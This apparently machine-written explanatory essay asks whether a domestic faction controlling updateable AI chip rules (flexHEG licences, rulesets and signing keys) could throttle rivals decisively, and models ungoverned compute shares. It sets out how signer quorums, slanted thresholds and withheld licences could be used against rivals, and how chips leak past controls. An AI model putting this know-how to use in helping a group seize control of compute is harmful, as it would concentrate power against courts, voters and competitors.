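# Would control of AI chip rules give a domestic faction decisive power while other hardware stays ungoverned?

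## What control of AI chip rules would consist of

Chip rules are conditions that a security processor on an AI chip enforces and that an authorised party can update. Researchers have proposed them mainly for agreements between states, to give each government proof that the others are keeping to agreed limits on AI development. The rules would also work within a single country, where a group that gained control of the updates could throttle (slow, limit or stop) the chips of its domestic competitors and opponents.

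### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip (accelerator and GPU mean much the same) does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and AI models consist almost entirely of this arithmetic. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it means multiplying an input by those numbers and adding up the results. In training, a developer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, whether to answer a question or to run a software agent through a long task.

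Training a large AI model requires many chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would take roughly 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that leading developers had reached by 2025. A cluster of 100,000 would take about twelve days at peak speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of peak, which is closer to what large clusters achieve. The chips exchange intermediate results constantly, so they need to be side by side or joined by very fast links, and the same number scattered across thousands of offices could not easily do the job.

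Inference needs many chips because popular services handle enormous numbers of requests, though each takes little computation, and because the largest models do not fit into one chip's memory. The number of chips sets how many copies of a model an organisation can run at once. A company that lost half its chips would normally still have its best model, but could run only about half as many copies.

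Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts add up computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Two stocks of chips with the same total can therefore differ a good deal in what they can train.

### The flexHEG design

One of the most detailed public proposals for chip rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

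The design starts with a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller processor. If someone tries to break in, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device needs to sign statements about itself and prove what it is. A manufacturer could also have the system permanently ruin the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Under this design, whoever controlled the rules could not destroy a rival's hardware by sending a command.

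Control is exercised through a smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It has access to all data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it can encrypt, sign or block them. To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, for example, each guarantee processor would count the operations that went into an intermediate result and pass the result on with a signed receipt. The next device would add its own count to the total. Once a run reached the cap, the guarantee processors would block further operations. The devices can do this without reporting to a central office.

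The rules are part of the guarantee processor's updateable software. A manufacturer would typically install the first ruleset at the factory, and the device would accept a replacement only if it carried the right cryptographic signatures. Any device can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Who holds the keys is a political choice, and Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Domestic capture becomes a danger when one group in a country can direct enough signers to approve a new ruleset.

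Signatures alone would not force a new ruleset on an unwilling owner, who could decline it. A guarantee processor could therefore require a new firmware update at regular intervals and block the chip if none arrives. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval. They explain that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could intercept a "stop" message, so the only reliable way to halt a chip remotely is to withhold the permission it needs to continue.

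This makes throttling slower than the word "off-switch" suggests. Suppose an authority stops renewing a rival's permissions, each permission lasts three months, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. A third of the rival's chips would stop within one month, half within six weeks, and the last at the end of the third month. A rival that had renewed everything the day before would have almost three months of full use in which to go to court, move its work or warn the public. The signers could shorten the interval to a week, but the change would have to arrive in an update, which an alert owner could put off until the old deadline. A group planning ahead would shorten the interval for everyone first, perhaps on security grounds, and withhold permissions later.

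All of this depends on the hardware resisting tampering by an owner with physical access to it. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to withstand even state-level attackers, but they expect early versions to be less secure, perhaps relying on locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras.

### Verification, rulesets and licences

The same hardware could support three very different powers.

Under verification alone, a chip's owner uses it to prove a claim to somebody else, for instance that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without disclosing the model or the exact figure. A regulator who received no proof, or an unwelcome one, would still have to act by ordinary means such as a fine or a court order. Verification could help a hostile government pick its targets, but it would not give anyone a way to stop the targets' chips.

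A ruleset goes further, because the guarantee processor blocks the forbidden use before it happens. Petrie and colleagues expect a ruleset to be the same for every owner, so it would be poorly suited to targeting a particular one. A cap on training runs that held back a rival laboratory would also hold back the rule-makers' friends. The device can count operations and check signatures, but it cannot establish who benefits from a computation or what they intend to do with the result, so it could not apply a rule against "computing for the opposition".

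Operating licences get round that problem, because an authority can issue them device by device. A device carries out certain actions only while it holds a valid licence, which is a signed file that normally has an expiry date. The requirement might cover only very large training runs. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement covering ordinary use as well would amount to a remote off-switch. The authority would have to know which devices belong to whom. A registry of owners and locations would help, and early versions of the scheme would probably need one for occasional physical inspections. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so refusing a licence for the hardware would also affect the cloud company and its other customers using that hardware. The design also allows an authority to approve training runs one at a time, which could let it target only the developer.

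Location restrictions can act as hidden licences. A restricted chip works normally only if it can show that it is close to a trusted landmark, a computer whose response time gives a rough measure of distance. This measurement can usually identify only the country a chip is in, so distance alone would rarely distinguish one domestic owner from another. But if the chip's signals reveal its identity, the landmark's operator can disable it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous signals, or landmarks run by several states, as partial remedies.

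To throttle chosen rivals, a group would need either licences that it can withhold from a named owner or a ruleset that it has slanted. Slanting the rules would not be hard for someone who held the keys. The signers could set a training cap just below the size of a rival's next run and exempt government data centres. They could approve a list of "safe" workloads containing only their allies' models. They could also forbid large models from leaving governed chips, a rule that the flexHEG report lists for safety purposes. Besides losing chips, a rival subject to that rule would have its best model stuck on hardware that the signers control, with no lawful way to move it to older machines. Most crudely, a ruleset could single out devices by their identifiers.

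A permanent layer of firmware could limit what later updates may contain, but the 2025 report concludes that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define in advance, and without error, what counts as a backdoor or a kill switch. David Dalrymple, who devised the original flexHEG concept and co-wrote the report, had included such a limit. The report adds that those with the power to set rules might not choose to limit themselves. The same hardware could therefore enforce rules even-handedly or selectively, depending on which updates the signers approve.

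A weaker safeguard is a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of permitted uses to which a chip returns when its licence or ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small clusters, or inference on models the authorities had approved in advance. With a baseline in place, refusing a rival a licence would restrict its computing, starting with large training runs, but would not end it.

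### What exists in December 2026

No system is in force for throttling domestic owners of AI chips, and no chip on the market contains a complete flexHEG, though some of the parts exist. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips run, and its recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data during processing and lets a chip attest to its own configuration. But an owner who skips a firmware update still has a working chip, and no law obliges a domestic buyer to accept enforceable rules. Petrie and colleagues estimated in 2025 that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. They also proposed studying whether a firmware change could turn processors inside existing chips into guarantee processors, which would shorten the wait if it worked.

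The closest thing in American legislation is the Chip Security Act, an export bill introduced in May 2025 in response to the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording is clear enough about scope. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. On that wording, the bill would not cover a chip that an American company buys and runs in the United States. The requirement concerns a chip's location, and the quoted passages contain no duty to slow a chip or switch it off.

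The mechanism need not be on the chip. Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists company attestations and location signals from the chip as the other options. The industry has disputed the feasibility of even these measures, which are far simpler than a flexHEG. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, but they put nothing in writing and the company did not confirm his account.

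As of early December, the bill is close to passage but not yet law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed to attach three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, negotiators had not yet released the final text, so details of the March version may change.

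Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own initiative. On 30 November it said that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The purpose is also to establish where chips are. Tracking by signal would still supply one thing that a licensing system needs, a chip that can reliably prove its identity. Petrie and colleagues describe a path like this, in which export controls create demand for security features and governments later require them more widely. The current bill does not commit Congress to the later steps.

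### Faction, rivals and decisive advantage

A faction here is a group inside one country that has gained control of the chip rules and uses that control to increase its own power. It might be a leader's inner circle that can give orders to the licensing agency, or officials working with a friendly AI company. A government that enforces a chip law evenly, under court supervision, is not a faction, even when the law causes some firms heavy losses. The faction's rivals are the domestic firms, institutions and political groups it wants to weaken, including AI laboratories and bodies that own hardly any chips, such as opposition parties, courts and newspapers.

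A faction has a decisive advantage if its lead is large and lasting enough for it to take or keep political power against the combined resistance of its rivals. Rivals can resist with lawsuits, votes, strikes and money as well as with AI, so a faction with more computing power than any laboratory in the country might still lose an election or a court case and be unable to ignore the result.

Two lesser outcomes are easy to confuse with decisive power. The first is a commercial advantage, where throttling delays a competitor's next model by a few months and customers move to the faction's favoured company. This may be worth billions, and it may be corrupt, but it does not change who governs. The second, more serious outcome is a temporary lead, where the faction's AI systems are clearly more capable than any rival's but the rivals are on course to catch up. That lead becomes decisive only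 if the faction can use it, before rivals catch up, to secure a hold on power that no longer depends on the lead.

Throttling takes compute away from rivals but adds none to the faction, which needs its own chips, or allies with chips, to gain anything beyond the damage. How much compute it can take away depends first on older chips, which manufacturers sold without enforceable rules and which make up essentially the whole installed base today. Rivals might add to them with stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list hoarding legal, rule-free chips and secretly manufacturing new ones as ways around an international regime, and a domestic firm could try either. Rivals might also use data centres abroad, under another government's jurisdiction. And they might draw on gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers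 get the same AI capability from less compute each year.

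## Three answers to whether control would be decisive

People who write about AI chips imply three answers to how much a faction would gain from controlling the rules. The first is that control would nearly settle a domestic contest. The second is that so much compute and know-how would escape the rules that rivals could still compete. The third is that a faction strong enough to capture the rules would hardly need them, because it could already stop a data centre by other means.

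Few of these writers discuss domestic rivals directly. Among those who do, Vipra warns in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, published in an Oxford journal of international affairs, that governments could shut down computing they find inconvenient, which could include "normal commercial activity under a state that favours certain corporations over others". Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, lists "suppression of commercial competitors, or politically motivated denial of computing access" among the risks of hardware controls. Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) says that both domestic and foreign users would fear that Washington "could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters".

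Vipra and Gomes name the danger but don't estimate how much advantage control of the chip rules would give a faction over rivals who still held other hardware. Most of the material for an estimate comes from related debates, mainly about export controls on China and treaties between states. The three positions below are therefore reconstructions, and none of the writers quoted holds any of them in full.

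### Control would be close to decisive

1. Advanced AI runs on compute. A developer needs many chips to train a leading model and many more to run it at scale.
2. Chips are easier to find, count and withhold than the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and skilled people.
3. The stock of chips grows so quickly that those made after the rules take effect soon outweigh those made before.
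4. A few companies hold most of the stock, so a handful of decisions could throttle most of the rivals' compute.
5. The faction can exempt its own chips and those of its allies.
6. A large enough lead in advanced AI can be converted into political power.

Conclusion: control of the rules on new chips gives a faction something close to a decisive advantage over domestic rivals.

People who want governments to regulate AI through compute generally accept Premises 1 and 2. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping very large training runs. They expect it to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". If they are right, the same tools aimed at a few named companies would stop those companies' largest runs.

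Sastry, Heim and colleagues are a well-known academic source for the second premise. They argued in 2024 that compute is a good point for regulation because authorities can detect it, deny it to people and measure it. Data and algorithms lack these features, since anyone with a copy can make another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how communities might share AI resources, argues that a resource that is "trivial to meter and to deny" tends to end up enclosed, with a few holders deciding who may use it. The study is about shared public computing, but a faction would be exploiting the same property. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the Sastry paper, calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could also "entrench authoritarian regimes".

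One of the flexHEG authors wrote in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the data centres built over the next few years "will constitute most of the future's AI hardware". The essay mentions this in passing to argue for urgency and gives no calculation. Gomes argues that regulators do not have to reach every old machine if they "govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", because the ungoverned fraction then shrinks as the stock grows. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals similarly allowed years of transition while new production met stricter standards. Gomes's argument depends on all new AI chips carrying the rules. If only some did, the ungoverned stock would also keep growing, and its share might not fall.

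Evidence for the fourth premise comes from Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. This makes the chips easy to locate, but it does not show that their owners are the faction's rivals, and some of the largest owners might well be its allies.

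FlexHEG's designers provide the most telling support, because they want the technology built and have no reason to exaggerate its dangers. In discussing a worldwide regime, Aarne and Petrie concede that "certain configurations" would give the governments in charge "significant power, which could be abused to advance their particular interests". They also say that device-specific licences issued by the government where the device operates would give that government "substantially more power over individual users". Petrie and colleagues write that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

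Aarne and Petrie describe one way lopsided control might arise, in which a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from an international ruleset, then refuses to sign any change that would free everyone else's. They warn that this could concentrate power. A domestic faction holding the keys would not need to find a flaw, because it could write its own exemption.

None of this means that control would be decisive. "Significant power" over chips is less than power over a country, and the sixth premise has to show how one would lead to the other. Writers on compute governance mostly don't address that premise. The best-known argument for it comes from a different literature, represented by Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes how a few executives or officials with exclusive access to the strongest AI might seize power. All six premises also depend on the hardware existing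 and working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) called enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and no chip on the market has yet shown that it works.

### Control would leak

1. Chip rules bind only the chips that carry them. Rivals can keep older chips, acquire hoarded or smuggled ones, or rent machines abroad.
2. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI capability every year.
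3. A finished model is a file that rivals can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train.
4. Rivals can resist a faction with capable AI even if the faction's is better.

Conclusion: throttling would cost rivals time and money, but would not put them out of the game.

A recent statement of the first two premises is *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published on 29 April 2026 by the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. It argues that American policy towards China rests on "a hardware-centric approach to AI capabilities that the technology has since outgrown". It gives three reasons. Demand for AI makes controls hard to enforce, and smugglers reportedly move chips through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers increasingly gain from more efficient algorithms, better model design and cheaper ways of running models. The benefits of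 AI also depend more and more on how widely people use it, so a widely used smaller model may be worth more than the largest one.

Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released strong open-weight models at far lower cost than its American competitors while under export controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limited Chinese firms' compute, but argues that the firms adapted and that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

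That conclusion is less reassuring for a faction's rivals than it first seems. Chatham House still recommends governing compute, but it wants governments to combine chip controls with compute thresholds, checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud, and limits on the queries people may run, because evading all of these together is much harder. A faction could combine them too, and it would not need allied governments to agree to measures at home.

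Compute thresholds are rules that apply once a training run passes a set number of operations, and critics doubt that a fixed number tracks danger well. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls such thresholds "an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponization". Al Ramiah and colleagues favour thresholds but admit that better methods "would soon render any fixed threshold outdated", and they suggest that expert panels lower the number regularly. A misplaced threshold is a serious fault in a safety rule, but a faction trying to hold back a competitor would not care whether its threshold measured danger accurately. If the rules could be updated, the faction could lower the threshold whenever the competitor found a way to stay under it.

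Barnett's paper is more useful on the third premise. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on "a single cluster of only a few GPUs". The weights of the top open models total about a terabyte and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett also reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to settle how soon a throttled developer would recover, but even a threefold annual drop is fast by the standards of most industries.

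Aarne and Petrie, writing about flexHEG, think the capabilities of the compute-rich are "very likely to continue to exceed the capabilities of those with less compute", because algorithmic advances that let a small developer do more with its chips usually help a large one too. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. The small developer can now do what used to take 30,000 chips, and the large one what used to take 300,000, so the small one has made progress but is still behind by a factor of ten.

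Aarne and Petrie find this reassuring because they imagine that those with the most compute will be broadly responsible actors, who can use their lead to build defences against whatever others do with weaker systems. But if the leader is a faction that has just restricted everyone else's compute, then by the same reasoning, efficiency gains alone will not rescue its rivals.

But the reply assumes that both sides learn of each improvement and can use it equally well. A throttled laboratory might have better researchers, or might be shut out of discoveries the faction keeps to itself. The reply also shows only that the ratio of effective compute stays the same, not that a tenfold difference in compute produces a large difference in what the models can do. If rivals mostly need AI for legal research, writing and protecting their computers, they might reach an adequate level and lose little by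 being second.

Petrie and colleagues also concede part of the first premise. They expect their flexHEG devices to govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI, because determined actors "will always be able to access at least some concentrations of compute" outside the system. The size of those concentrations matters. Gomes cites a smuggling network, which American authorities broke up in 2025, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be some 5,000 chips, or a twentieth of a 100,000-chip cluster. Other networks surely existed, so this case is weak evidence of the total. But it suggests that enough chips can leak to run good models for many users long before enough leak to train the largest ones.

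### Control would add little

1. To throttle rivals, a faction must direct the people who sign rules and licences, and must stop courts and legislators from overruling them.
2. A faction with that much hold on the state can already stop a domestic data centre by cruder means.
3. Large AI data centres are easy to find, and those at home are within reach of the faction's own police and officials.

Conclusion: chip rules might change how a faction attacked its rivals' computing, but would hardly change whether it could.

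*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), published about eight months before the same team's full flexHEG report, makes this argument. It accepts that governments could use the technology for surveillance and control, but says that this would "not be qualitatively different from what a motivated government could achieve" with simpler methods. For example, a government could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful AI chips and require those companies to monitor and control how customers use the chips. The paper also argues that governments convinced of AI's dangers would impose some kind of control anyway, and that automatic rules on the chip would be better for privacy and the rule of law than inspections and reporting requirements.

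*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), an engineering proposal for building shut-off circuits into chips, supports the same conclusion. It calls direct physical control of data centres "the most straightforward governance method" and presents off-switches as a remedy for chips that end up in places with limited oversight, which would not include a domestic rival's data centre near the capital.

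Petrie and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report that the mechanisms would not allow governments to "intervene in their operation on an arbitrary, ad hoc basis", a reassurance that did not survive in the same form. The reassurance holds for a ruleset that applies equally to everybody and that several parties must approve. But even the 2024 report listed expiring licences for large computations among the possible uses, and the licences in the 2025 report would let an authority shut down a single owner's chips. The claim that chip rules add nothing new to a government's powers is much easier to defend for common rules than for licences.

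Someone who thinks the rules do add something can reply that throttling needs fewer people to cooperate. Closing a data centre by force takes police officers, probably a judge, and perhaps an electricity company, and any of them might refuse or talk to a reporter. Petrie and colleagues promoted their automatic rules in 2024 partly by arguing that they reduce the need for "intrusive monitoring and costly after-the-fact punishment", and a faction would benefit from that too.

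The number of people a faction would need depends on how the licences work. Suppose nine officials hold signing keys and any approval takes seven signatures. A faction would need seven officials to pass a slanted ruleset, but only three to deny a rival its licence, since the remaining six could not reach seven. Requiring many signatures protects against bad rules but, if the requirement also covers licences, makes it easier to cut somebody off. Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement for licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so all of them would have to agree before a chip stopped working. If the same arrangement applied to the nine domestic officials, the faction would need all nine to deny a licence.

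Throttling can also be more selective than seizure. Seizing a cloud company's data center cuts off every customer it serves, including hospitals and banks whose complaints the faction would want to avoid. Refusing to approve one developer's training runs would not affect those customers.

The claim that throttling would be quieter is weaker. Officials could present a refused licence as a failed safety audit, which would attract less attention than police vans. But the owner would know at once, and would have until the current licence expired to complain. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities should be able to prove which licences they have issued. Gomes goes further and asks for tamper-evident logs of every enforcement action, open to independent auditors, and for civil society groups to have formal standing to challenge decisions. Those safeguards would leave little secrecy. Cruder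 methods would also suit a faction in a hurry better, because a raid takes effect the same day, while a licence may take months to lapse.

### Domestic rivals and foreign states

The evidence about leaks comes mainly from China's response to American export controls, and a domestic laboratory is in a different position. China has its own chip designers and factories, and the American government does not control its police. An American company has a registered address, audited accounts and executives whom American prosecutors can charge. It could not easily smuggle chips for years or build its own chip industry. A domestic rival would therefore probably cope less well with losing hardware than China has. But a domestic rival can sue in its own country's courts and may win over voters, who can replace the politicians behind the rules. Chinese laboratories had no comparable influence over American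 controls.

Vipra argues that hardware controls will push target countries to build their own semiconductor industries, and so fail at their stated purpose, while governments will keep their greater power to watch and restrict people and companies. Controls that leak badly abroad might therefore still be effective at home.

Control by a faction also has to meet a lower standard than a worldwide ban. Barnett is concerned with AI systems so dangerous that nobody should be able to build one, and a regime against them fails if even one hidden cluster produces one. A faction can tolerate many hidden clusters, as long as its rivals stay too weak to stop it. Many of the ways Barnett says control could fail, such as a small stock of untracked chips or a model that runs on a few GPUs, would defeat a worldwide ban but leave a faction's advantage largely intact. Others, such as fast algorithmic progress,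 would weaken both the ban and the faction's advantage.

The safeguards also transfer badly to a purely domestic scheme. The flexHEG proposal's main protection against abuse is to require signatures from several states with different interests. Writers who worry about a single state holding the keys usually mean the United States. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, for example, calls American tracking and remote disablement of chips an "enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Foreign governments might reduce that power by insisting on keys of their own. A domestic scheme would have only domestic signers, and a faction that already controlled appointments might choose most of them.

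### Where the answers part

The view that chip rules add little rests on a comparison between throttling and a state's other tools, so it could hold however strong throttling turned out to be. Knowing the size of the effect would make that comparison easier. The disagreement between the other two views depends on four matters of fact and judgement.

Coverage is the easiest factor to measure. For control to be nearly decisive, the ungoverned share of chips must fall quickly, and rivals in particular must hold few ungoverned chips. The country could still have many old chips if most of them belonged to the faction's allies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could register existing chips and recall some to add the new controls, which would reduce the ungoverned share faster. If the rules arrived late or covered only some new chips, rivals would have more ungoverned chips.

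Domestic coverage could matter less if rivals rented compute from companies in countries the faction does not control, or moved there. But Sastry and colleagues point out that controls built into hardware "travel with" the chips, so they keep working abroad. If the law also covered exports, an overseas data centre might depend on the same signers as a domestic one. It is unclear whether rivals could find enough foreign chips that are not subject to these controls, and whether the faction could stop them from using those chips.

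Aarne and Petrie's reasoning implies that a rival with a tenth of the chips stays behind, but not how far behind in practice. Having less compute might leave the rival with a weaker model or with fewer copies of an equally good one. The gap also depends on whether rivals can obtain a strong model that somebody else has trained, in which case they would need their remaining chips only to run it.

Finally, a lead has to last long enough for the faction to use it. Rules that covered each new generation of chips could renew the lead every year, while better algorithms, foreign suppliers or a court ruling could end it. Six months might be enough for a faction that could use the time to change how the country chooses its government, but a faction that still had to face the same courts and voters afterwards might gain very little from a lead of several years.

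## How much compute the rules would miss, and for how long

When a law requiring chip rules took effect, the rules would not cover any AI chips already in use. As governed chips were added, the older chips would make up a smaller share of the total each year, at a rate that would depend mostly on how fast the stock of chips grew.

### The stock, its growth and its owners

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that uses company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage to follow the AI industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to use in a data centre, or 12 million if they take six.

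The stock tripled during 2025. It grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Epoch AI puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. The computing power of the TPUs (Google's in-house chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026. Since the stock is the sum of past sales, if sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth would move towards the same rate.

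Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. For their share to rise this much, the five must have bought more than 71 per cent of the compute that chipmakers sold in between. Google holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's holding to its own TPUs. These shares are approximate because the data miss some owners.

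The companies that train leading models often own little hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rent nearly all of them from cloud companies. If a faction throttled OpenAI, the company would have almost no old chips of its own and would depend on those that cloud companies were still willing to rent to it.

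### The ungoverned share

If from a certain day every new chip carries the rules, and nobody modifies or retires the old ones, the amount of ungoverned compute stays constant while the total grows. If the total multiplies by G each year, the ungoverned share after t years is 1/Gᵗ. With G = 2.6, 100 units of old compute would be part of a total of 260 units after one year, 676 after two and 1,758 after three.

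| Yearly growth of the stock (G) | Ungoverned after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.6 | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The formula does not depend on the size of S. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, but such an error hardly affects the result unless it changes from year to year.

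The growth rate matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it will be in 2028. Epoch AI expects growth in 2026 to be close to 2025's threefold increase, because the largest cloud companies are raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year and chips are becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective annually. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output, and Epoch AI says it may not keep rising so fast after 2026.

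The row for G = 1.5 is close to what would happen if sales stopped growing. If a stock has grown 2.6-fold in the past year, about 62 of every 100 units in it arrived during that year. If chipmakers sold another 62 in each following year, the total would be about 162, then 223, then 285, and the ungoverned share would be 62, 45 and 35 per cent. Even with flat sales, governed chips would outnumber the old ones within two years.

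The model starts from the date when all new chips carry the rules, which could be years after a law passes. Installation delays would push the start back a little further, because ungoverned chips already in the supply chain would keep arriving in data centres. With a three-month delay, the running stock after one year would be about 2.0 times the old stock instead of 2.6 times. A late start would also leave more ungoverned compute in absolute terms. If the rules began three years later than planned and growth held at 2.6 times a year, the old stock would be 17.6 times as large, although its share would then shrink along the same curve.

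### Two equal fleets

Suppose a faction has one million H100-equivalents when the rules begin, and its rivals together have the same number. If both sides buy chips at the industry's pace, each will have 2.6 million a year later, of which 1.6 million are governed. If the faction then refuses licences for its rivals' governed chips and keeps its own running, it will have 2.6 million usable H100-equivalents against their one million. The ratio would be 6.8 to one if it waited two years, and 17.6 to one if it waited three.

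The rivals might anticipate this and refuse to buy governed chips. That would save them money, but they would still end up with one million chips while the faction's fleet kept growing. They would do better to find new chips that the rules don't cover.

Let f be the fraction of the rivals' new chips that escapes the rules. Measured against a starting fleet of 1, the rivals have added Gᵗ − 1 by year t. After the faction switches off what it can, they keep the original 1 plus f × (Gᵗ − 1). The faction's lead is therefore

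Gᵗ / (1 + f(Gᵗ − 1)).

The ratio of the faction's compute to its rivals' approaches 1/f over time but never exceeds it, where f is the share of new chips that escape the rules. If one new chip in ten escapes, the faction can never have more than ten times its rivals' compute.

| Share of rivals' new chips that escapes (f) | Faction's lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
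| 0 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 17.6 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

A leak of one chip in ten makes little difference during the first year, because rivals still get most of their remaining compute from old chips. By the third year, the leak has cut the faction's lead by more than half. After about two and a half years, leaked chips give rivals more compute than the old ones do, and from then on the faction's lead depends mainly on how much of the leak it can close.

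A badly drafted law might produce a value of 0.4. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. If only Nvidia had to build the rules into its chips, and rivals bought chips in the same proportions as everyone else, nearly 40 per cent of their purchases would escape them. Rivals would soon move more of their orders to other suppliers, and Google already relies mostly on its own designs. The upper rows of the table apply only if the law covers every significant chip designer.

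It also has to say which chips count as AI chips, probably by setting a performance threshold, and manufacturers could design chips to fall just below it. Nvidia did this for the Chinese market with the H20, which met American export limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. Each has about 15 per cent of an H100's raw speed, so together they had the raw speed of about 144,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of the compute in the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold that year. Aarne and Petrie think that imperfect thresholds can still work. They note that after Washington revised its definitions in October 2023, buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

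Even large-scale smuggling might give a small f. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At about $25,000 per H100, that would be about 120,000 chips. The rivals in the example would add 5.8 million H100-equivalents over two years, so smuggling on that scale would replace about 2 per cent of their lost purchases.

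A baseline ruleset, the minimum set of permitted uses that signers could not withdraw, would enter the formula in the same way as a leak. If it guaranteed every owner the use of a tenth of its governed chips, the rivals would keep that tenth whatever the faction did. The people designing the safeguard could then debate how large the guarantee should be. A guarantee of 5 per cent would allow a lead of up to 20 to one, and a guarantee of 20 per cent would allow a lead of up to five to one.

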